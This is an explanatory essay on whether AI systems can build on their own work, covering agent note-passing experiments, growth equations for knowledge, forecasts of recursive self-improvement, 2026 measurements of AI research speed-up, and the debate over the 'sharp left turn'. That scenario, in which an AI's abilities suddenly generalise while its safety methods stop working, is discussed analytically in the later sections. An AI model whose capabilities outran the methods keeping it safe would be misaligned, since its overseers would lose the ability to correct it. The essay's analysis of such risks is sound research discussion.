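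Passing discoveries on doesn't always improve behaviour. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents decided how much to give to one another. After each of 10 generations, the half that had earned the most survived and advised the newcomers. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those based on GPT-4o became less so, and those based on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable gain. The experiment had no comparison group without selection, so the newcomers may have drifted towards these strategies for reasons other than selection.

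In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept everything fixed except a shared set of notes. In each of 10 generations, new agents attempted the tasks that were still unsolved, discussed what had worked and condensed the discussion into advice. On 50 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro test, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 64 per cent, compared with 54 and 42 per cent for two systems that improve the agent itself.

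The agents' notes helped with new tasks, which is better evidence of learning than a rising total of solved tasks. When unsolved tasks get ten attempts, the total would rise even if the agents learned nothing. Wang and colleagues gave the finished notes to agents facing 20 new abstract puzzles that both models had failed on a first attempt. GPT-5.4-mini solved 23 per cent without notes, 43 per cent with notes from agents based on the same model, and 38 per cent with notes from Haiku's agents. Knowledge can therefore pass between models from different companies, although 20 puzzles is a small sample.

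Agents can also learn things they could not have invented. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong models developed new languages while working together, and weaker models learned some of these languages even though they could not construct their own.

### What gets lost between notes

The most carefully controlled of these experiments shows how much a chain of agents can lose. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as which of two buttons to press first. An agent that knew nothing about a game almost always failed, while one that had read a 300-character summary of the rules nearly always succeeded. Liu then compared one agent that played eight lives with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left a 300-character note.

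Chains improved up to the last generation with all six models tested, but more slowly than single agents. For four of the models, eight generations achieved about as much as one agent did in four lives. To find out why, Liu varied what the agents and the note writers could read. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in the last four lives on the ten games where its chain lost most.

| What each new agent receives | What the writer of the note has read | Score out of 5 |
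|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| No handover, because one agent plays all eight lives | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had experienced the events, so replacing the agent did not reduce performance. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. If a rule takes several lives to work out, the first agent sees only a puzzling detail and leaves it out of its summary. A later agent that sees the matching detail then has nothing to compare it with.

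The notes resemble the leaky ratchet. Across all the games, GPT-6.1 Sol kept a correctly stated fact in its next note 89 per cent of the time and added a missing one 14 per cent of the time. If those were the only changes, gains and losses would balance when notes contained about 56 per cent of the facts. The actual share levelled off at 50 per cent after the fifth life.

This makes the full record valuable even when nobody can read all of it every time. Liu's design follows an earlier experiment in which chains of people who left messages about video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Liu's games differed in ways that could explain the gap between people and models, including a new starting position in each life, so the result does not show that people pass on knowledge better.

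### Building on a public record

Two larger projects kept a public record of everyone's work. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where agents submit solutions to open mathematical problems, read each other's best attempts and discuss them. A program scores every submission. Between the site's launch in March 2026 and May, agents found the best known solutions to 11 problems.

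One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, the number of coins that fit around another identical coin. In 11 dimensions, the record was 582 for about 40 years, until more recent work raised it to 593. One team's agent then posted an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped very slightly. Another agent found a better way to reduce the overlap, noticed that many of the resulting values were almost whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact solution.

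Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend this solution. The agents found that their arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared 496 positions, and used that pattern to reach 604 spheres. The record shows how each agent used the previous one's work. But the researchers did not run the same agents without letting them share work, so nobody knows how much longer the agents would have taken alone.

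In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) report on 13 agents that worked for nearly 12 days on transferring knowledge from existing language models into a new one without training it. The agents published 1,703 contributions, including failures and untested ideas. Their best method built on a chain of 145 contributions from 15 accounts. After five days, most of the work focused on one approach, so the researchers added displays of neglected ideas and told eight agents to read them first. Within a day, agents began to explore a part of the model they had ignored.

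The agents also checked each other's work 165 times and reported no failures. Those checks covered 95 contributions, about 6 per cent of the total. Zhang and colleagues say that measuring the benefit of sharing would require comparing these agents with others that have the same computing budget but no shared record.

### Byrnes and locked-in mistakes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that language models can keep such a process going by themselves. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, from early 2026, he said that they struggle more the further they move from anything people have written. He pointed out that one human brain design, barely changed since the African savanna, built all of civilisation, and he expects a different kind of AI to do the same.

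A critic replied in the comments that human progress over thousands of years does not depend on one person learning continually. Each generation learns what it can and gives the next a better start, and language models could do that too. A million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, and a month later their developer could train the successor on the combined total of about 19,000 years, though much of it would overlap.

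Byrnes granted that having a model think for a while, write up its conclusions and train only on those might work a little. But he expected some of the conclusions to be wrong. Training would lock in these errors, the model would reason from them confidently and make more, and in the long term it would get "dumber and dumber". Human mathematicians, by contrast, built mathematics from nothing, without proof assistants. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes adds that if such a system worked, its continual learning would come from the program that assembles the data and retrains the model, rather than from imitating people.

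Another commenter answered that the danger comes from training on unchecked output, and that agents could run experiments, ask people to review their work, and train on the results. The commenter wrote that nobody would teach a schoolchild from the raw notebooks of a million graduate students, and that people turn such notes into papers, then reviews, then textbooks.

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had four small language models from different developers solve mathematics problems. A solution entered their shared memory only if every other model accepted it, and the models then trained on the accepted solutions. Their average score on four tests rose steadily over the rounds, from 41.5 to 54.8 per cent. When Zhuang removed the peer check, the final average was 37.8 per cent, lower than the starting score.

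Both sides can therefore claim support. The models got worse without a filter, as Byrnes predicted, but improved with one, even though it consisted only of other small models, not a proof assistant. Retraining also mattered, since the average reached only 45.5 per cent when the models shared solutions without training on them.

Peer checking works best when models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers accepts a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all learned the same misconception from the same web pages, all three may accept the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, and adding more checkers will not help. A million copies of one model have the same problem, unless an experiment or a different kind of checker can contradict them.

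Liu's notes add evidence that mistakes can persist without multiplying. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated a wrong statement in the next note 60 per cent of the time and corrected it only 16 per cent of the time, yet only 6 per cent of facts in the later notes were wrong, and far more were missing. The agents played the game again in every generation, so they had a chance to notice mistakes, which a model training only on its own conclusions would lack.

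Byrnes's comparison with human mathematicians is not entirely one-sided. Mathematicians had no proof assistants, but they could count, measure land and argue with each other, and they too accepted some mistakes as settled results. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. People corrected such mistakes because different people kept re-examining old results, and a population of models would need to do the same.

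The evidence strongly contradicts the claim that models cannot build on their own work at all, but it bears much less on Byrnes's long-term claim. The experiments with successive generations lasted about ten generations or fewer, on problems that researchers had chosen, with models that had already learned from human text. None required the models to create a field of knowledge and keep it sound over hundreds of generations. In practice, developers don't need a closed system. Experts spent weeks explaining the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and the next models can train on their explanations.

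### What people still add

AI use may also reduce what people contribute to the public record. Answers on a public forum remain available to other people and for training future models, but a programmer who asks a chatbot instead gets the answer in a private conversation.

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites. Judging by users' votes, the average quality of posts did not change, so chatbots had not replaced only the worst questions.

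Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline at Stack Overflow, but none in programmers' communities on Reddit, where they suggest that social ties kept people involved. Both studies cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release and measure activity rather than knowledge. Fewer posts might mean lost knowledge if the missing ones would have reported new software bugs, but not if they would have repeated old questions.

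Some of this knowledge survives elsewhere. An AI company that keeps its users' conversations can see which answers failed and, if its terms allow, train its next model on the corrections. That model would contain information about the bug, but a programmer or a rival model searching the public web would not find it.

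## How fast the stock of knowledge can grow

Economists describe the growth of knowledge with an *ideas production function*, an equation that relates what a population learns each year to its research effort and to what it already knows. A common version is:

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the amount added per year.
- L is research effort, for example the number of full-time researchers.
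- θ (theta) is efficiency, or how much a given effort achieves.
- λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers add twice as much knowledge. If λ is 0.5, they add only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) determines how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is positive, each discovery makes the next one easier, as calculus did for engineers. If φ is negative, people have already made the easy discoveries and the rest are harder.

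Nobody can count ideas, so economists measure A by its effects, such as the number of transistors on a chip or how much an economy produces from the same labour and capital. Measured this way, A covers less than everything a population knows and can use, because a theorem that nobody applies, for example, leaves it unchanged.

### Falling research productivity

*Research productivity* is the percentage growth in A divided by the number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured it for several industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and found it falling sharply nearly everywhere. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took about 15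 per cent more researchers than the one before.

Research productivity has fallen more steeply in the US economy as a whole. Since the 1930s it has fallen by a factor of 41 while research effort has grown 23-fold, so the economy's productivity now grows at roughly half its earlier rate. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether percentage growth is the right benchmark. The choice matters a great deal for chips because density rose about two-million-fold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher now adds far more transistors than one did in 1971. If λ is 1, the figures for chips imply that φ is about 0.8, while those for the US economy imply about −2.1. Existing knowledge therefore helps chip designers, but not enough for a fixed number of them to sustain the same percentage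 growth, which would require φ to be at least 1.

### The same stock with more effort

Now suppose that human designers and a population of AI systems have exactly the same stock of knowledge and work on the same problems. The term A^φ is then the same for both, and it cancels when we divide one group's rate of discovery by the other's:

AI rate ÷ human rate = (θ_AI ÷ θ_human) × (L_AI ÷ L_human)^λ

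Even if the AI systems inherit everything people know, they therefore won't add to knowledge faster than people do unless they put in more effort, are more efficient, or both. If they inherit less than people know and φ is negative, the equation implies that they add to their own stock faster than people add to theirs, but only because they are finding things people already know, just as students learn faster than researchers discover.

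A numerical example shows what more effort can do. Let λ be 1 and φ be −2, close to the figure for the US economy. Suppose that knowledge initially grows by 1 per cent a year with ordinary effort, and let m be the number by which AI multiplies that effort. If A0 is the starting stock and t is the time in years, solving the equation gives:

(A/A0)^3 = 1 + 0.03mt

Knowledge has doubled when the left side reaches 8. With ordinary effort (m = 1), doubling takes 7 ÷ 0.03, or about 233 years. With 1,000 times the effort, it takes about 12 weeks. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with φ = 0.8, the figure for chips.

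| Doubling of knowledge | Ordinary effort, φ = −2 | 1,000 times the effort, φ = −2 | 1,000 times the effort, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 233 years | 12 weeks | 27 days |
| Second | 1,867 years | 1.9 years | 31 days |
| Third | 14,933 years | 15 years | 36 days |

If φ is −2, each doubling of knowledge takes eight times as long as the last. A thousandfold increase in effort therefore makes knowledge grow very quickly at first, but by the end of the third doubling it is growing by only about 2 per cent a year. If φ is 0.8, the rapid growth hardly slows.

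If λ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in effort has the effect of a 32-fold one, and with φ at −2 the first doubling takes more than seven years instead of 12 weeks.

### When new knowledge adds effort

The table assumes that effort jumps once and then stays constant, but new knowledge can also help fund more research. In an earlier version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues (2017) attribute past exponential growth to large increases in effort that offset falling research productivity. Human effort can grow only as fast as people can train and employ researchers, while AI developers can copy a trained model as often as their chips allow.

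Suppose that effort grows in proportion to A^s, so that each doubling of knowledge multiplies effort by 2^s. Putting A^s in place of L makes dA/dt proportional to A^(λs + φ). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λs + φ − 1). Growth therefore accelerates only if:

λs + φ > 1

If the left side equals 1, knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate. If the left side is below 1, growth slows, however fast it was at first. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, growth accelerates only if s is greater than 3, which means effort must increase more than eightfold each time knowledge doubles. With λ still at 1 and φ at 0.8, s only has to exceed 0.2, or about 15 per cent more effort per doubling.

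Growth that meets the condition can become very fast. If φ is −2, s is 4 and growth starts at 1 per cent a year, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. In the equation, knowledge becomes infinite 100 years after the start. That is impossible, so something the equation leaves out, such as the limited supply of chips or of things left to discover, must slow growth before then.

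### Estimates for AI software

Most research on this kind of feedback concerns AI systems that improve AI software. Here A is the software's efficiency, or how much work it can do on a given set of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so s is 1 and the condition becomes λ + φ > 1.

Researchers usually express this condition through the *returns to software research*, r = λ/(1 − φ). This is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

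Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision, where records of efficiency are unusually good, but slightly below 1 for a computer chess program. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, the fifth takes more than five years with r at 0.4, 19 days with r at 1.2, and four days with r at 3.6.

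Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from such ranges. They concluded that once AI can fully automate AI research, there is about a 60 per cent chance that it will fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it will fit in more than ten years of progress.

These probabilities depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. To estimate this, the researchers asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. The paper describes these limits as especially speculative. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

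Ege Erdil, who has worked on such estimates at Epoch AI, expects the change to take decades rather than years. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argues that progress in AI software needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers' ideas. If neither can replace the other, a million extra AI researchers sharing the same chips will mostly wait for results. Past data cannot settle whether one can replace the other, because the number of researchers and the supply of computing power grew together, and nobody knows how much progress each produced.

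AI could also increase the supply of chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, adds two feedback loops to the one in software. AI systems could design better chips and could help build and run the factories that make them. Both would raise s above 1 and ease the shortage Erdil describes, but a new factory takes far longer to build than a new version of a program.

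### What the measurements of 2026 show

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and outside researchers published several measurements of how AI affects AI research. These measurements concern effort, efficiency and what models can do, but none gives the growth rate of A.

The best known is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that some abilities were still growing exponentially after METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. But people already know how to do these tasks, so a model can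 double its time horizon without adding anything to human knowledge.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, accounts for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might change the trend as well.

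METR and Epoch AI both find that AI progress is uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

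Measurements of everyday work give much shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's results, using the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also considers the objection that some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible. That could explain a large part of the gap, because even a perfect agent would never reach 80 per cent if more than one task in five were impossible at every length.

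*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks for OpenAI's researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

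These figures describe how reliably the agents complete the tasks researchers choose to give them. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure ability alone (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). It also does not measure how valuable the completed tasks were.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff gets as much done as a full team without them, agents make a team as productive as one two-thirds larger. That gain is substantial but far smaller than a thousandfold increase in effort. Such answers are also unreliable. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, it gave little weight to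 a staff survey because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find such effects hard to estimate.

The amount of AI labour has grown faster than its apparent value. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its researchers worked. An agent's day is not equivalent to a person's, so this figure doesn't show that L in the equation is about four times as large. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI therefore expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

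Some forecasts are based on the share of research that AI leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. But that share alone doesn't determine how much faster the research goes. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.33 times as fast. The gain could be larger if Claude also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if its share consisted of the less important projects.

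*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to measuring θ. It tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human expert on each task with about 43 per cent of the experimental computing power, making it 2.3 times as efficient. The plausible range for that ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the test covered only eight tasks and 24 experts.

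How fast this ability is improving depends on the measure. In computing power saved, the best models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores still double only every 14.6 months. A model can reach an expert's score much sooner without ending up much further ahead. The final score may matter more for the growth of knowledge.

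TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests part of this ability by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human expert. A model can therefore be excellent at running a research project but only slightly better than chance at choosing one. However, the benchmark treats the experts' preferences as correct, so a model would lose marks for preferring a proposal that they had underrated.

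METR made the most direct estimate of speed after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

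Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published part of the case relies heavily on an index that combines benchmark scores. The index can show that one model is better than another, but ten points at the top of the scale may represent more or less new knowledge than ten points lower down. If AI has doubled the pace, m is about 2 for this kind of research. Whether it keeps rising depends on λs + φ, which we can't work out from a single speed-up.

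### Waiting for experiments

If AI helps scientists think of ideas faster than they can test them, untested ideas pile up. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a week and can test five. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, the backlog grows by 15 a week instead of five, but the laboratory still tests only five. It learns more only if it chooses better hypotheses to test, runs better experiments or uses some of the time saved to run more experiments. Better choices could help a great deal, as TasteVal shows for AI research.

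Speeding up one part of a project, even enormously, has a limited effect if the other parts stay slow. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR gives an example from programming. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and complete at most twice as many projects. They could use still more code only by doing projects that need more of it than before, which might bring little benefit. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of the post's assumptions.

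The same limit applies to experiments. If experiments take half the time in a research project and cannot go faster, unlimited thinking speed makes the project at most twice as fast. The first doubling of knowledge in the earlier example, with φ at −2, would then take about 117 years instead of 12 weeks. If experiments take 10 per cent of the time, research can become ten times as fast, and the doubling takes about 23 years.

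A laboratory can run more experiments at once if it can pay for the equipment, but it can't always shorten them. A thousand trials that each follow patients for five years still take five years when run side by side, and researchers can't use the results to design the next trial until the first ones end. In its September report, OpenAI names computing power as a limit on AI research that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Mathematics has hardly any experiments to wait for, so faster thinking can speed it up much more.

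## Does the comparison with evolution still hold?

The measurements of research speed cover only a few years of AI work. People who forecast a much larger jump often rely on the longer history of evolution. Natural selection shaped life for billions of years, and then one species went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of that time. Whether this history is relevant to AI depends on what caused the human jump and whether the same cause exists in AI development.

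### Pope's argument

In a much-discussed essay in April 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the comparison with evolution does not hold. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that the funder Open Philanthropy gave the essay the $50,000 first prize in a contest that September. Pope was arguing against the *sharp left turn*, a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow across many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often cite human evolution as a precedent.

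Pope begins by noting that what an animal learns during its life dies with it. Its offspring receive its genes, which selection changes only slightly from one generation to the next. The animals in a species therefore learn an enormous amount in total, and nearly all of it is lost.

Humans began to pass on some of that learning through culture. Brains already learned far faster than genes changed, so knowledge could then accumulate quickly. On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly, and the jump came when culture reduced the loss of learning between generations.

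AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because training changes a model's weights directly and the weights persist. To copy evolution's method, a developer would have to train many separate learners for billions of steps each, delete them all, and make one small change to the design of the next batch. Researchers have tried milder versions of this. One used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner learners than on the outer process that tuned them. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all the inner computation.

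Developers train each new model from scratch, which looks like the animals' problem. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11 per cent as much computation as the newest one, so even perfect reuse would help only a little. He concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks it, forecasters have no reason to cite evolution.

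### Checking the arithmetic

Pope estimates the speed of culture from three numbers. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, that a generation lasts 20 years, and that one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture. Twenty years contain about 631 million seconds, so:

2 × 631 million ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000

Natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster. The arithmetic is correct, but some inputs are more reliable than others. The length of a generation is almost certainly accurate to within a factor of two, and two updates a second is a deliberately low guess. But nobody has measured what fraction of updates survives. If it were one in ten million, culture would advance 126 times faster.

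The rate of speech gives a rough check on that fraction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a finding that people convey about 39 bits a second when they speak, in all 17 languages studied. If each brain update supplies one bit, the 126,000 bits a person adds to culture equal about 54 minutes of speech. That is a plausible amount for a lifetime's original contribution, though nobody knows how many bits an update supplies.

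The calculation also has a hidden fourth input. It treats one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection, although Pope suspects that the brain's update is worth more. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved an upper limit on how much information selection can add to a population in one generation. For sexual reproduction and weak selection, the limit is approximately:

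N × V ÷ ln 2 bits

N is the population size and V is the variance in relative fitness, which measures how much individuals differ in their expected number of offspring. With 10,000 individuals and a variance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,400 bits. If selection reached that limit and each brain update supplied one bit, one person's contribution would exceed evolution's by a factor of less than 90.

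Selection can fall far below this limit, especially when it is strong. The calculation also counts only one person's brain. If all 10,000 people contributed something different, culture's lead would rise again to almost 900,000. Defensible inputs therefore give a lead of anywhere from under a hundred to nearly a million. The result depends most on the fraction of learning that survives, the value of one evolutionary step, and how much people's discoveries overlap.

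None of these figures measures how fast people's tools improved. The estimate of 100,000 is a count of learning steps, and most of what a brain learns never changes the tools people make. The estimate therefore doesn't contradict the ratio that Perreault measured, which was nearly six over 1,000 years.

Pope's conclusion about AI does not need the exact figure. It needs only a large bottleneck in animal evolution that AI training lacks.

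### What models in use still lose

AI systems keep what they learn in training but may lose what they learn while doing a task. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his automatic transcripts, but that he still hired a person because the model could not learn his preferences over time. What a model discovers during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends unless it is saved, much as what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

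This loss could be the kind of unused reserve that Pope thinks AI lacks, so its size matters. Saving a year of output at the rate OpenAI reported in early 2024 would have made a large training set about three or four times as big. Even if models now write a hundred times as much, the set would become hundreds of times as big, and much of the added text would be repetition. But volume is a poor guide to value, since a few checked discoveries could be worth more than trillions of ordinary words.

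A reader of Pope's essay later asked whether models that write out very long reasoning have brought back evolution's two-level structure. Another reader replied that developers can train a model on its own reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot put an animal's observations into its genes.

### Two routes to fast progress

Pope accepts that progress could be fast. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply at about the point where they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out training data that gives them new abilities. To get better at bioengineering, for example, a system might run and analyse biological experiments in a cycle much faster than human science.

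He expects either route to produce a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general. In his account, humans became good at many things because successive generations widened and improved the material that the next one learned from. To become good at a new field, an AI would need new data from it, just as scientists can take a theory only so far without experiments.

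AI agents now do some of both kinds of work for their developers. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. That is far less than a factor of 100,000, but people still directed most of the research during the period the estimate covers.

### Animals that pass on what they learn

The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit replied in October 2023 that Pope's account of animals is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals teach and imitate. Mothers pass on microbes and chemical signals, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons are *mirror neurons*, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. Kulveit regards these as a high-capacity channel for copying behaviour. Ways round the bottleneck have therefore evolved many times, yet only humans went on to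 a rapid rise in capability, which is odd if passing on more learning offers such a large gain.

Field observations support the claim that animal cultures change. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes Imo, a young Japanese macaque who in 1953 began rinsing sand off sweet potatoes in fresh water. Within ten years the macaques were washing potatoes in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste. By the 1980s some were digging pools in secluded places to keep thieves away.

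Kulveit suggests that an earlier change made it worthwhile to transmit more. Ideas may have begun to spread between brains well enough to sustain themselves. This would have started a second evolutionary search, which would have led to the discovery of fire, symbolic communication and trade between specialists. In his thought experiment, one exact string of 128 bits is a magic spell that makes whoever repeats it 50 per cent fitter. A species could easily transmit 128 bits and still never find the right string. If the human jump was like this, measuring how much information could be transmitted would have given no warning of it.

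He does not claim to know that this happened. He argues that Pope's conclusion starts with "if we understand the mechanism", and that nobody understands it. He also thinks AI learning is obviously inefficient, because GPT-4 kept nothing of a new idea once a new conversation began.

Pope answered that the animals already pass on as much as their channels can carry. Suppose genes gain one useful bit per generation and mothers can teach their young up to 1,000 bits. After 10,000 generations, the species has 11,000 bits, only 1,000 of them from teaching. Human culture lets each generation add to everything it received, so knowledge grows faster. If each generation added 100 learned bits, the total over the same period would exceed a million.

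Kulveit disputed that the channels were full. Mirror neurons could probably carry much more than animals use them to carry, so transmitting more must not have been worthwhile. He compared symbolic language to a modem, which lets an old telephone wire carry far more data than a voice call. People also seem able to teach some apes sign language, which suggests that a new method of communication can work on an existing brain. Such a change could happen more suddenly than a gradual increase in data.

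Later research partly supports both Kulveit and Pope. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents influence their offspring. They concluded, as Kulveit's reply requires, that neither cumulative change nor accurate copying is unique to humans. But Morgan says in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) that the animal systems eventually run into constraints and stop developing, which is the plateau Pope described.

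Morgan's explanation of the plateau is closer to Kulveit's. He thinks animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals, which people use even to cook breakfast. If so, human culture differs in its *open-endedness*, the ability to keep extending such sequences. *The transition from animal to human culture* makes the stronger factual claim that animal traditions generally do not improve or become more complex at all. Researchers thus largely agree that only human culture keeps growing, but they have not established why.

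If open-endedness was the decisive step, language models got much of it from human text, since they already write plans with many nested steps. In that case, how much information any channel can carry would matter less than whether models can keep a body of knowledge sound as they extend it by themselves, which Byrnes doubts.

### Whether the human jump is evidence

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also replied in October 2023, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He argued that forecasters should not disregard evolution. He reasoned that if civilisation had developed through slow, steady gains over millions of years, people who knew that history would worry less about sudden jumps in AI, so the actual history must be a reason to worry somewhat more.

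The two disagree about how likely the human jump would have been if learning systems had no general tendency to jump. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that learning systems have this tendency, and that it would have made the human jump certain. Pope holds that the way evolution works made the jump almost certain even without the tendency. If so, learning that the jump happened leaves the probability of the tendency at about 50 per cent. If the jump had only an even chance without the tendency, the probability rises to 67 per cent. Mowshowitz later accepted that if evolution's path was certain enough in advance, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it instead of citing the path.

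He also thought Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble culture. People find better ways to teach and prepare material for their children to learn from, and AI systems would do the equivalent for each other. He thought a system as good as a human researcher, running faster and in many copies, would speed up research by orders of magnitude. Even if it took over one role at a time, he expected vast superintelligence within years, after an industrial age of centuries and an information age of decades.

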